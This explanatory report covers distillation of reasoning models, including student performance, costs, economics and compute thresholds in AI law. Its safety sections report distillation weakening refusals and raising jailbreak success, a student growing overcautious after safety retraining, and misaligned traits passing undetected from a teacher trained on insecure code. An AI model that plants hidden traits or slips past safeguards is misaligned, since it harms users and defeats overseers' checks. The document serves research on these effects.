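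Students lose more on long tasks. Lù and Reddy also tested their student model, which had learned to operate websites from Gemini 3 Pro, on ServiceNow, a business platform that was not in its training data.

| Test | Untrained student | Trained student | Gemini 3 Pro | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (sites used in training) | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 52% |
| WorkArena (ServiceNow, simpler tasks) | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 39% |
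| WorkArena++ (ServiceNow, longer tasks) | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% | 19% |

The student's skills carried over to a new platform surprisingly well. The drop from 39% to 19% came with longer tasks on the same platform, so unfamiliar pages can't fully explain it. Long tasks combine several smaller ones, and one mistake can ruin the result.

Part of the shortfall is due to size. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without the distillation training scored the same as the student on WebArena but almost twice as high, 18.9%, on the longer tasks. Distillation let the student match a model three times its size on the benchmark closest to its training data, but not on longer, harder tasks. Comparing the models only by their WebArena scores would miss this difference.

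### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In principle, trace fine-tuning should make calibration worse, because the student learns to copy the teacher's expressions of confidence without gaining the knowledge that justifies them. Suppose a teacher gives its GPQA answers with 70% confidence and gets about 70% right. A small student that copies the stated confidence but gets 34% right is badly overconfident. Gudibande and colleagues warned of this in 2023, suggesting that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. Their own student models were an example, with an authoritative tone but poor recall.

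It is harder to show that distilled reasoning models are more overconfident than other reasoning models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) finds that reasoning models mostly give confidence scores of 90% to 100%. On easy tests, they are right so often that the overconfidence barely shows. A distilled student would give similar scores with lower accuracy, so its overconfidence should be easier to see, even if distillation only passed on the teacher's habit of giving high scores.

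### Whether refusals survive

Distilling reasoning into a chat model tends to weaken its training to refuse dangerous requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) describes the effect as systematic and finds it whether or not the distilled model reasons before it answers. The effect is unsurprising in a model trained on mathematics, because the reasoning traces it learns from contain no refusals and fine-tuning alters behaviour well outside the subject it covers.

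DeepSeek's students had a further disadvantage because the intermediate version of R1 that wrote their reasoning traces hadn't yet been through the final round of reinforcement learning, in which DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless. Even the finished R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions in the company's own tests, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When the questions were wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the rates were 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. A separate filter on DeepSeek's own service cuts R1's jailbreak rate to 4.3%, but people who download a model don't get the filter.

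A student model can learn caution from its teacher if the training data contain it. Gudibande and colleagues' students became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. This doesn't always work. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make models safer by training them on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Only 3.1% of the attacks worked on the teacher, but its students became easier to jailbreak than before and worse at grade-school mathematics. The researchers suspect that the students learned how to word a refusal without learning when to refuse, and that distillation amplified the teacher's few failures.

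Developers can retrain a student for safety afterwards, but it may then refuse too many harmless requests to be of much use. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two such methods on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. With both, the model refused every harmful request that appeared openly in a long text, but it was less reliable when it had to piece the request together from fragments. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with one method and 41.2% with the other.

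### Traits that pass along unasked

A student can also acquire traits that nobody deliberately put in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. Across the animals and trees tested with GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

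A version of the experiment that used reasoning traces is more relevant to distillation. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher misaligned by training it to write insecure code, then had it solve mathematics problems. They kept only traces that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on these traces still gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students of normal teachers did not. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as detectors could find the trait in the data.

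The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. It failed, for example, between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, but worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think began from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, states the condition a little more loosely, requiring base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched".

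A theorem in the study helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. Instructing or training a model to love owls also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same parameters can best match those numbers by changing in the same way, which makes it love owls too. In a different model, the same numbers correspond to different parameter changes. But the theorem covers only a single small step, and real fine-tuning takes thousands of larger ones.

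Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues had trained their open-weight models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions were the same as in training, and in 12.9% when there were none, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same cause.

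Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern for someone copying a rival's model. Neither R1's students nor s1 shared a base model with their teacher. Teacher and student do share one when a company trains several specialists from the same model and merges them again through distillation. A hidden flaw in one specialist could spread to the merged model, even if the company had filtered that specialist's traces.

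More visible traits can transfer without a shared base model. Tu and colleagues trained specialists in chemistry, physics and other fields by different methods, some of which preserved general skills better than others. Students trained on the specialists' traces had much the same balance between special and general skill as their teachers, even when they belonged to a different model family. Over 27 comparisons, the rank correlation between teacher and student was 0.96. When the researchers kept a specialist closer to its original model, its students also kept more of their general skills, so distilled models inherit some of their losses from their teachers.

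### When a student beats its teacher

A student that only imitates its teacher can at best match it. To do better, the student needs training data that is better than the teacher's average attempt, and developers most often get it by filtering the teacher's solutions. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem in a quarter of its attempts. If it tries 16 times, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%. A developer who keeps only correct solutions can then train the student on a correct solution to a problem that the teacher usually gets wrong.

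R1's development includes a case of a student outscoring its teacher on some benchmarks. DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem from Dev2, kept the correct and readable ones, and used them with other data to train Dev3. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 74.0% for Dev2, though the difference is only about one problem. Dev3 also led on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (77.3% against 73.9%) and slightly on LiveCodeBench, but was half a point behind on MATH-500. The same kind of filter may explain why Tu and colleagues' chemistry student outscored its specialist.

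Filtering out wrong attempts isn't always necessary. Hou and colleagues' best student took 90% of its traces from the copy trained with reinforcement learning, and beat that copy on general reasoning, although most of the attempts it learned from were wrong. The other 10% came from the stronger Qwen3-14B, which may have helped, but the researchers put more weight on the variety of the attempts. They had a language model label the method behind each solution and found 138 different methods, most of them rare. Larger sets of attempts covered more of the rare methods, and students trained on those sets used rare methods more often and solved more problems with them. A student can therefore combine methods that its teacher seldom used. A method that appears in none of the attempts has to come from elsewhere, such as a better teacher or the student's own reinforcement learning.

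## What it costs to discover a reasoning method and to copy it

A student model trained on R1's reasoning traces gains much of R1's reasoning ability without repeating its reinforcement learning. How much money this saves depends on which costs one counts. Discovery and copying both require a base model. The cost of discovery also includes failed experiments, hardware, software and the reinforcement learning run, while the cost of copying includes the problems, the teacher's computing time, the filtering of its traces and the fine-tuning.

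Headlines tend to compare most of the costs of discovering a reasoning method with only one of the costs of copying it. For example, Tim Kellogg titled his notes on s1 "The $6 R1 Competitor?", according to Simon Willison's weblog, but the $6 covers only 26 minutes of fine-tuning.

### What the published figures pay for

| Model | Published cost | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
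| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.576 million | The final training run | Earlier research and test runs |
| R1 | $294,000 | Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and the data for it | V3, and experiments on smaller models |
| MiniMax-M1 | $530,000 | Three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips | The base model and all experiments |
| DeepScaleR | $4,500 | Reinforcement learning on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model | R1, the distillation and the base model |
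| Sky-T1 | $450 | 19 hours of fine-tuning on 8 chips | The teacher's traces and the base model |
| s1 | $6 | 26 minutes of fine-tuning on 16 chips | 59,000 teacher traces, filtering and the base model |

None of the figures includes salaries.

DeepSeek's cost figures assume that renting one Nvidia H800 chip costs $2 an hour. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 512 of these chips for 198 hours and cost $202,000. Creating the fine-tuning data cost another $10,000, and the rest of R1's training cost $82,000. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older chips, but doesn't say what that work cost.

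The base model, V3, cost 19 times as much as everything that turned it into R1. DeepSeek spent 2.788 million chip hours on V3, or $5.576 million, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Many readers still took it for the full cost. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* added a note attributing the misreading to the public, not DeepSeek.

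Rental prices also understate what a company spends when it has to buy its hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, estimates that DeepSeek has invested more than $500 million in GPUs. Only part of that should be attributed to R1, because the same chips served other projects and DeepSeek shares resources with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from. But a newcomer with $294,000 and no cluster, software or experienced staff could not have made R1.

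The $6 figure for s1 is too low even for the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took 7 hours of Nvidia H100 time, so $6 implies a rent of 87 cents per hour. One cloud service rented the same chip for $2.49 per hour in April 2026, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). At that rate, the fine-tuning would cost about $17.

The missing teacher costs are larger. Muennighoff and colleagues needed Gemini's traces for their whole pool of 59,029 questions, not just for the thousand they trained on. If those traces were as long as the average sample in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, they came to 316 million tokens, which would have cost about $700 at DeepSeek's launch price for R1 output ($2.19 per million tokens). Filtering the pool with Qwen and Claude models added to this. The team also had to train on the full pool to learn that a thousand examples were enough, and that took 56 times as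 many chip hours as the final run.

The archived *Sky-T1* post describes the $450 as the price of three passes over the training data at a cloud company's rates. The teacher model, QwQ, was open-weight, so the team didn't have to pay a rival for access, but producing the traces still required running QwQ.

DeepScaleR is the hardest to classify, because its developers did use reinforcement learning. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained it on 40,000 mathematics problems using 3,800 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours. It scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, up from 28.8% and just above the 40.0% that Ollama's *DeepScaleR* page lists for o1-preview. The gain held up in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test. But the developers started from DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which had already been trained on 800,000 samples, so the $4,500 paid for improving an existing distilled model. Luo, Tan and colleagues cite the high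 cost of repeating R1's reinforcement learning directly as a main obstacle for groups like theirs.

A low price also means little if the result is doubtful. Open-RS3, a similar project, reports using just 96 hours on a cheaper chip, but its gains didn't hold up in the same re-test.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer repeats what DeepSeek did to make its 32-billion-parameter student. The training data had 804,745 samples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. By the usual rule, one pass over them takes

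6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI development, puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute used for copying. A ratio that large makes copying seem to require almost no resources.

Some of the missing steps add little compute. DeepSeek made two to three passes over the data, which brings the fine-tuning to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a teacher like R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, needs another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write the samples. The true figure for generation is higher because DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and discarded the wrong ones.

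The student's base model is a different matter. The Qwen team gives 18 trillion tokens as the size of the pretraining data for its Qwen2.5 models. If the 32-billion-parameter model saw all of them once, its pretraining took

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The student's total is then about 87% of R1's, and both estimates are too rough for the difference to be meaningful. The student has far fewer parameters than R1, but it uses nearly as many per token and was pretrained on more text.

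Most of R1's total is pretraining too, so it's fairer to compare only the training for reasoning. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip hours for this stage, 5% of what it used for V3. If the chips had worked as efficiently as in pretraining, they would have performed about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. They probably performed fewer, since reinforcement learning leaves chips idle more of the time. The student's fine-tuning took about an eightieth of that upper estimate.

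The teacher's tokens account for a larger share of the total in dollars than in FLOP. At R1's launch price, 4.3 billion tokens would cost $9,400, close to the $10,000 DeepSeek spent creating its fine-tuning data. Tokens from a frontier model can be many times more expensive. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the same data would cost $108,000.

Estimating the cost of fine-tuning requires an assumption about how much of a chip's top speed the developer uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, another Epoch AI analysis, take 15% to 35% as a plausible range for pretraining and fine-tuning. In that range, with H800 chips at $2 an hour each, two to three passes of fine-tuning would cost $3,000 to $9,000, and pretraining the student's base model would cost $5.5 million to $13 million.

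| Costs counted | R1 | 32B student | R1's cost as a multiple of the student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of R1, but only the student's fine-tuning | $5.9 million | $3,000–9,000 | 600 to 2,200 |
| Training for reasoning, including traces | $294,000 | $13,000–19,000 | 15 to 23 |
| Everything, including base models | $5.9 million | $5.5–13 million | 0.5 to 1.1 |

The headline comparison in the top row is misleading because it counts the cost of a base model on only one side. Developers can download Qwen2.5-32B for free whether they want to copy a reasoning method or do reinforcement learning, so the comparison should count the base model's cost on both sides or on neither.

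The middle row is the best estimate of what distillation saves a developer who already has a base model. It reduces the cost by a factor of 15 to 23 with a cheap teacher, but only by about 2.5 with a teacher priced at $25 per million tokens. The student is also somewhat weaker than R1. A developer who will settle for a smaller gain can avoid most of this cost, since a thousand traces of 10,000 tokens would cost only $250 even at the higher price.

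These costs cover only the runs that worked. A distiller also has to find a good recipe, and Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find theirs. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls learning from another model's outputs "fundamentally a research problem". He reports that his team used millions of GPU hours on a US government supercomputer, as well as cloud credits, to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3. For comparison, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts all the training for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, at 1.4 million hours on H100 chips, or about $2.75 million. The supercomputer's chips are slower, so the hours aren't equivalent, but generating the data was clearly a major expense.

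Buying a teacher's outputs still has a financial advantage that the table doesn't capture, because a developer can pay as it goes and stop at any time. A research cluster requires a large commitment before anyone knows whether the research will succeed. For this reason, Lambert describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute", and it is particularly useful to companies that have money but can't get enough chips.

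### Copying outputs and copying ideas

Besides training on text from someone else's model, developers also copy ideas. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the details. Muennighoff and colleagues recount that other groups tried to reproduce the results with tree search, which explores many partial solutions and extends the promising ones, and with several models working together. Then DeepSeek showed that a simple reward for correct answers was enough. Anyone who read the R1 paper could drop the other approaches without using any of R1's output.

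A developer that copies the idea behind a reasoning method avoids the failed experiments, but still has to pay for its own base model and reinforcement learning. Training on a teacher model's outputs also avoids much of the reinforcement learning, but only for skills the teacher already has. A developer that copies the idea can in principle surpass the original developer, because its model learns from its own attempts.

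Ideas are also much harder to keep secret. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

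A better-documented case is RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built it within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing that program's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. The team therefore came close with little more than an outline, but the saving in compute was modest.

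Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-model developers face. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Researchers and ideas also move in both directions between leading developers and those behind them. Epoch AI thinks copying a rival's outputs helps more, and guesses that it could make the gap several times smaller without closing it, but calls the evidence "patchy".

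### What followers spend on experiments

If followers could copy what works, they should need few experiments, and most of their computing budget should go to the final training runs for the models they release. Denain and Wu tested this with documents that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For each company, they estimated what fraction of its spending on computing for research and development went to training its released models, and compared that fraction with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

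| Company | Period | R&D computing | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

(The amounts for final runs follow from the shares and the totals.)

Both followers spent several times as much on other R&D computing as on final runs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists $530,000 for MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning, which is less than 0.4% of what MiniMax spent on R&D computing in a year.

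MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as expected of a company that copies, but Z.ai's is not. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu had to guess. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call the evidence on catching up inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars.

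The figure for OpenAI is also uncertain, because Epoch AI built it from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. OpenAI hasn't said what it spent on training o1, and the analysis allows anything from 1% to 30% of the base models' compute for o1 and its relatives. The cost of discovering the first widely used reasoning model is therefore uncertain by a factor of 30, even before counting the experiments behind it.

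The table is also hard to use as evidence about copying, because the money that didn't go to final runs paid for generating synthetic data and for models the companies never released, as well as for experiments. A company that copied others by spending heavily on running open-weight teachers would show a low share for final runs, just like a company that had to discover everything itself.

Some experiments are unavoidable even with a published recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) says that reinforcement learning has a less developed theory than pretraining, so the team had to run several experiments to find good settings for each base model. It reports how many days each stage took instead of a single price, because a price based on pretraining hours leaves out the later training stages and the repeated testing between them. In one stage, testing a full range of settings needed about 18 hours of computing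 but took several days because the cluster was unstable. This schedule is for a team applying a recipe it already had, without trying any major new ideas.

### The free-rider argument

Companies that pay for discovery have reason to object to rivals that copy cheaply. Anthropic did so in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), its February statement about three Chinese developers, and again in October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). In the 1960s, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued more generally that an inventor whose rivals can use an invention cheaply will capture only part of its value, so companies will invest less in invention than would be good for everyone.

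Suppose a new training method costs $300 million to find and earns its discoverer $50 million a month until a rival copies it, then nothing. The discoverer breaks even after six months. If rivals copy the method in four months, the discoverer loses $100 million, and a company that foresaw this wouldn't have looked for the method. Cheap copying hurts the discoverer here only if it lets rivals enter sooner or charge less. A copy that costs $15,000 but arrives after a year does the discoverer no harm.

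So far, the leading companies have kept investing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Discovery can evidently pay as well. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public shows a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing.

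These numbers are evidence against the strong version of the argument, that copying makes discovery unprofitable, but they don't rule out a weaker version. Much of the computing serves customers rather than research, and nobody knows what the companies would have spent without distillation.

It is also unrealistic to assume that a discoverer earns nothing after being copied. Customers may stay for other reasons, such as reliability or how well a model fits into their software. Epoch AI argues that a short lead puts pressure on companies to keep developing better models, because they can't keep a market without improving. In the example, the company whose method has just leaked has good reason to start on the next one if it can still expect a few profitable months from it. If the lead becomes too short, the company will still need to improve its models but won't earn enough to fund the work.

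Companies that discover reasoning methods also benefit from copying. They read the papers of companies such as DeepSeek, which publish their methods. They also use distillation, which lets rivals avoid the cost of discovery, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's February statement acknowledges. This spreads the cost of discovery over a range of products.

Finally, a company can lengthen its lead by hiding its reasoning traces, offering its best model only to selected customers, or trying to catch those who harvest its outputs. Anthropic said in October 2026 that, on early evidence, its new methods had reduced the amount of data that distillers collect from Claude by about 90% to 99%, though it can measure only the harvesting it detects. If the reduction lasts, outsiders will find Claude's outputs much harder to copy, but these methods would not protect the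 ideas behind Claude.

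## Whether training compute still predicts capability

Several governments use training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny, because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Distillation seems to undermine this practice. The argument goes:

1. A distilled model can match models that took far more compute to train.
2. Its own training compute gives no sign of this.
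3. Training compute is therefore a poor predictor of capability.

Whether the first two statements are true depends on which test the models take, and on what one counts as the distilled model's compute.

### Three measures of compute

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student shows how far apart the possible figures are.

| Measure | What it includes | DeepSeek's 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning compute | Only the training on the teacher's traces | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
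| Whole-model compute | Fine-tuning and the base model's pretraining | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Lineage compute | The whole model, the teacher's training and the writing of the traces | 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Claims that copying a model's reasoning takes almost no compute are true only of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning compute alone does not predict a student model's scores, because most of what the student can do depends on its base model.

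Whole-model compute predicts capability much better when the training recipe stays the same. DeepSeek trained its four Qwen students on the same 800,000 samples. The estimates below assume that each base model was trained once on all 18 trillion tokens of Qwen's pretraining data.

| Student | Whole-model compute | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| 7B | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 49.1% |
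| 14B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 62.1% |

More training compute goes with a higher score on both tests, but it stops predicting scores when the training recipe changes. Alibaba's own chat version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored between 16.5% and 26.7% on AIME 2024, and its total training compute is nearly the same as that of DeepSeek's student, since the fine-tuning added less than 0.1%.

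Such jumps also happen without distillation. The training that turned V3 into R1 added at most 5% to V3's compute, and reinforcement learning without a teacher had already raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. An observer who only counted FLOP would have missed that improvement too. The second statement in the argument is therefore true of reasoning training in general, not only of distillation.

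Lineage compute is the worst predictor of the three. Adding R1's training compute to that of each of the four students gives totals between 4.2 × 10²⁴ and 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a twofold range, although the students' AIME scores span 44 points. Yang and colleagues also found that a larger teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student.

It is also unclear where a lineage ends. V3's pretraining text included many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so R1's lineage arguably includes those models too. If a hundred students learn from one teacher, a regulator who adds up their lineages counts the teacher's training a hundred times. Lineage compute is useful for estimating how much compute was needed before the student could exist.

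### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took about 87% as much whole-model compute as its teacher, R1, so it doesn't show that a distilled model can match its teacher with far less. The comparison with OpenAI's o1 looks more favourable, because Epoch AI guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times as much as the student. That guess assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute. The student came fairly close to o1 in mathematics, scoring 72.6% on AIME 2024 compared with 79.2%, but was further behind in science, scoring 62.1% on GPQA Diamond compared with 75.7%.

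Epoch AI found the same difference between subjects in an April 2026 essay covering all the Qwen models distilled from R1. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI finds the size of this difference suspicious and warns against relying on individual benchmarks.

It therefore looks for cases in which a model kept about 95% of its performance across many subjects, and finds two rough ones:

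- Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved there.
- OpenAI's "mini" models run so fast that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling facts.

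The Olmo figure is in tokens and the OpenAI figure is in parameters, and Epoch AI isn't sure how either translates into compute. It guesses that distillation may reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks, which is probably too little to close a tenfold gap.

An error of that size matters a great deal when comparing two models with similar training compute, but much less when one used a thousand times as much as the other. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the argument's conclusion. Compute still separates small models from large ones, but it can't rank models whose compute differs by less than a factor of ten. For a narrow skill such as competition mathematics, even a hundredfold difference may not show which model is better.

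### Followers also scale up

Developers just behind the frontier still build very large models, which they would have little reason to do if training on a rival's outputs could replace scale. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 was almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 and by far the largest open-weight model at the time.

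A model's parameter count doesn't determine its training compute, because the model may use only a small share of its parameters for each token. If K3 used the same share as DeepSeek-V3 and trained on as many tokens, its pretraining took about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times as much as V3's. The real figure could be several times higher or lower.

K3's results also depended on which tests were used. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But those benchmarks included little serious mathematics, and on FrontierMath K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 thinks that distillation from American models accounts for some of the recent Chinese progress, but can't say how much. Moonshot is one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. If the accusation is right, Moonshot chose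 to train its own very large model even though it had access to a frontier model's outputs.

One company's choice is limited evidence, but the broader trend is consistent with it. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers' disadvantage in training compute has grown somewhat over the years, but their overall compute disadvantage has probably changed little, which it thinks is why the capability gap has also stayed roughly steady. But a country's best model isn't always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, for example, were probably inefficient for their size.

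### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Capabilities can spread to more developers while the biggest spenders stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model:

performance = A(H(investment))

H turns money into computing operations and depends on hardware prices. A turns those operations into performance and depends on how good the training methods are. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

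An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

Suppose a follower can train with 10²⁵ FLOP and a leader with 10²⁶, and that some capability needs 3 × 10²⁵ with today's methods. Only the leader can reach it. Then a new method makes each operation as effective as four were before. The follower's budget is now equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods, which is enough for the capability. The leader's is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁶, so the leader keeps its tenfold advantage and can reach new capabilities.

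This version of the model assumes that everyone benefits equally from the new method. Reinforcement learning for reasoning roughly fits that assumption, since both leaders and followers adopted it. Distillation from a rival doesn't fit, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. If only the follower gets the fourfold improvement, the leader's advantage shrinks from 10 times to 2.5 times. This kind of distillation therefore has a large access effect and hardly any performance effect at the frontier. Leaders instead use distillation to merge their own specialist models or make cheaper versions of their models.

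The largest investors can also restore their advantage by spending more. Pilz and colleagues observe that these investors have increased their spending much faster than others, and that they may keep some of their improved methods secret. The compute used for the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, a fourfold saving equals one year of growth.

A leading model's advantage shrinks as scores approach a test's maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute barely improves them. MATH was already close to this point when DeepSeek released the models distilled from R1. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on MATH-500 and R1 scored 97.3%, so R1's extra compute could add little to its score. This probably explains part of the enormous saving that Epoch AI found on MATH.

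Compute thus predicts who will reach a new capability first better than it predicts who will have it a year later. Pilz and colleagues argue that supervising the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", because dangerous capabilities are likely to appear in their models first. Governments would then have to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### What the laws count

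The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), these duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The same source records that the EU amended the Act in 2026. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026.

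The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider has to include the compute used to pretrain any model it builds on, to fine-tune that model, and to generate synthetic data that isn't public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out the compute used to train a teacher for distillation, to generate public synthetic data, and to run experiments that only informed its researchers.

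The EU therefore counts roughly the whole-model compute and leaves out most of the lineage. Oddly, the compute used to generate the same synthetic traces counts if the developer keeps them private but not if they are publicly available. The Commission excludes public traces because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. For DeepSeek's student, the difference is only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is too little to matter.

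A separate rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. As a guide, the European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if its modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The rationale is that a modification this large will significantly change what the model can do, but distillation shows that much smaller ones can too. DeepSeek's fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the base model's compute and added more than 45 points on AIME 2024. Even the training that turned V3 into R1 would have fallen far short of the threshold if another company had done it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

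California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a higher threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

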